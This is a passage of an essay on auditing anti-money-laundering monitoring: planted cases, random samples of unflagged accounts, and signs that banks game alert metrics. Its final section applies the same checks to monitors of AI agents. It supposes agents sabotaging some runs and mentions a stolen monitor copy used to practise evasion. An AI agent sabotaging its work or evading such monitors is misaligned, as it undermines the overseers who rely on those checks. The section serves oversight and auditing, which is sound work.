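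Simulated data can show which model better detects the schemes it contains, but not how much real crime a bank misses. Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023), who created AMLWorld, argue in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* that simulated data can be even better than real data for comparing models, because it is fully labelled, while much real laundering is never detected. *AMLgentex*, whose authors include staff of two Swedish banks, adds that existing simulations often ignore uncertain labels, the limited data each bank can see, and launderers' deliberate attempts to evade detection.

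Starting from real data solves only part of the problem. *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began with anonymised bank records and asked experts to define the laundering patterns. The team varied the patterns and checked that some were easy to detect and others hard. But their privacy method generated each transaction separately, which made behaviour over time hard to reproduce, and some simulated customers had implausibly many accounts.

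They warn that firms might mistake such quirks for signs of crime, or tune their systems to the planted patterns without getting better at anything else. The test score would then become another proxy. An auditor can reduce this risk by keeping the planted cases secret and replacing them each year. But she can plant only schemes somebody has thought of, so she also needs the random sample of real accounts.

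### Signs that a proxy has parted from the goal

Between full audits, some patterns in a bank's routine figures suggest that it is improving a metric at the expense of detecting financial crime, although each pattern also has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Alert yield rises, but so do the misses in random samples | There is more laundering to find | Run the same planted cases through the old and new settings |
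| The number of alerts follows the number of analysts | The bank hired because activity grew | Compare alerts with payment volumes and the dates of threshold changes |
| Reports surge after an inspection | The inspection exposed real gaps | Have outside reviewers rate the extra reports without knowing when the bank filed them |
| Closures fall mainly on one group | The group does carry more risk | Look in the closure files for evidence about individuals |

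An auditor looking for the second sign would have caught U.S. Bank, which capped its alerts to suit its staffing. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, which contains the examiners' procedures, says that a bank should not tailor its alerts solely to staffing levels. An auditor can check what happens to alerts after several analysts leave. If alerts fall the next month while payments continue as before, someone has probably changed a setting to suit the smaller staff.

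The third sign is the most ambiguous. Reports rose after inspections in Italy too, but the quality ratings suggested that many of the extra reports were worthwhile.

Small samples make the first sign hard to interpret. Suppose a bank finds three missed launderers in its yearly sample and six in the next year's. Even if nothing had changed, six or more of the nine would fall in the second year about a quarter of the time. Planted cases reveal a change sooner. If the old settings catch 60 of 100 planted schemes and the new ones catch 40 of the same 100, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

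### What stands in the auditor's way?

SAR secrecy limits who can judge whether a monitoring system serves its purpose. Bank examiners can read all the reports a bank has filed, and they must have access to the working papers from its independent tests, according to FFIEC's *Scoping and Planning*. Academics and journalists generally cannot see the reports. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* (2026) explains that even within an international bank, staff abroad may see American SARs only in limited circumstances, and that FinCEN's proposal would not change this.

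Most accounts without an alert have no SAR either, so this rule seldom prevents a random sample. The sample does intrude on privacy, because reviewers will examine the finances of 3,000 people, nearly all of them innocent. The bank could reduce the intrusion by hiding names until a reviewer sees a reason to look further.

A bank may also be afraid that the file on a suspicious account will show it should have reported the customer years ago. Regulators could help by promising not to penalise isolated misses that a bank discovers through random sampling and reports promptly. The promise should not cover a bank that finds many misses and leaves its system unchanged.

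Missing outcomes are harder to fix, because the bank rarely learns whether a reviewer's suspicion was right. The Wolfsberg Group suggests comparing the software's alerts with SARs that began elsewhere, for example with a bank teller. If tellers' referrals led to 100 SARs and the software had independently flagged 40 of the same customers, its recall might be about 40%. This comparison takes little extra work because the bank already has the files. But the true figure is probably lower, because tellers and software both tend to flag large cash deposits and may both miss a series of inconspicuous electronic transfers.

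Auditors also protect themselves. Asking for one more document carries little risk, but an auditor who approves a system that later turns out to have missed a major launderer may lose her reputation. The Wolfsberg Group reports that banks' model validation teams test all models in the same risk class equally because they expect regulators to examine the work. Three functions may review the same system: model specialists check its design and statistics, compliance staff check that it follows the bank's policies, and internal auditors check governance and look for gaps. According to the group, a new model can take months instead of weeks to introduce because of this overlap.

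The group's members pay for these reviews, so they have an interest in reducing their number. Still, none of the group's descriptions of the three reviews mentions a random sample of accounts without an alert. A bank could plausibly learn more by dropping some of the overlapping checks and spending the time on such a sample.

Bank examiners may not fill this gap. OCC (2025) allows examiners to reduce their scrutiny where they can rely on a bank's own independent testing, so they can miss the same problems that testing missed. When examiners do test transactions, they base the sample on known weaknesses, earlier findings and the bank's risks. This is a good way to find faults, but it cannot show how common they are unless the examiner knows each account's chance of selection.

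FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would limit auditors in another way. FinCEN states that neither examiners nor auditors should substitute their "own subjective judgment" for the bank's, and that independent testing should use "objective criteria". The limit has a sensible purpose, because an auditor who simply prefers different rules can cause a lot of work for no benefit. The proposal would also stop a bank from hiring an outside tester with a conflict of interest, such as a firm that wrote the bank's procedures.

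Random sampling and planted cases fit the demand for objective criteria well. They let an auditor report that the bank probably missed between 530 and 2,570 launderers, which is an estimate rather than her own preference. The bank could still dispute whether that number is too high, but it could settle much of this in advance by writing down how many misses it would accept and why. Without such a figure, a cautious auditor might treat the demand for objective criteria as a reason to check only the paperwork, the part of her work least likely to draw a complaint.

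### Checking other AI monitors

Random sampling can also be used in any other system that searches for rare harm, but the rarer the harm, the more cases reviewers must check. If an AI agent tries to sabotage its work in 1 run out of 1,000, reviewers need about 3,000 unflagged runs for a good chance of finding one. At 1 run in a million, they need about three million. A company would then have to rely more on planted cases and on heavier sampling of risky tasks, such as those where an agent can change security settings.

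A second AI model could do the first round of reviews cheaply. But it may miss the same cases as the monitor, so people should still review some of the runs that both passed.

Planted cases may be easier to use here than in banking, because a company can write sabotage attempts into copies of real records and see which ones its monitor flags. As with simulated payments, the monitor may react to signs that a record is artificial, so the auditor should include harmless records edited in the same way.

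| Check | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Random sample of unflagged activity | Complete logs from outside the monitor, and the right to choose the sample |
| Planted cases | A private copy of the monitor with its current settings |
| False alarms by group | Flags, dismissals and restrictions for each type of user |
| Alerts matched to staffing | Dated records of threshold changes, alert volumes and reviewers |
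| Reviewers' accuracy | Permission to mix known cases into their work without telling them which |

A company may reasonably refuse to let an auditor take copies of its logs or monitor, since the logs contain users' private messages and an attacker could use a stolen copy of the monitor to practise evading it. The auditor can instead work on the company's own computers and publish only the counts. But the company should not choose her sample or tell the monitoring team when the planted cases will arrive.
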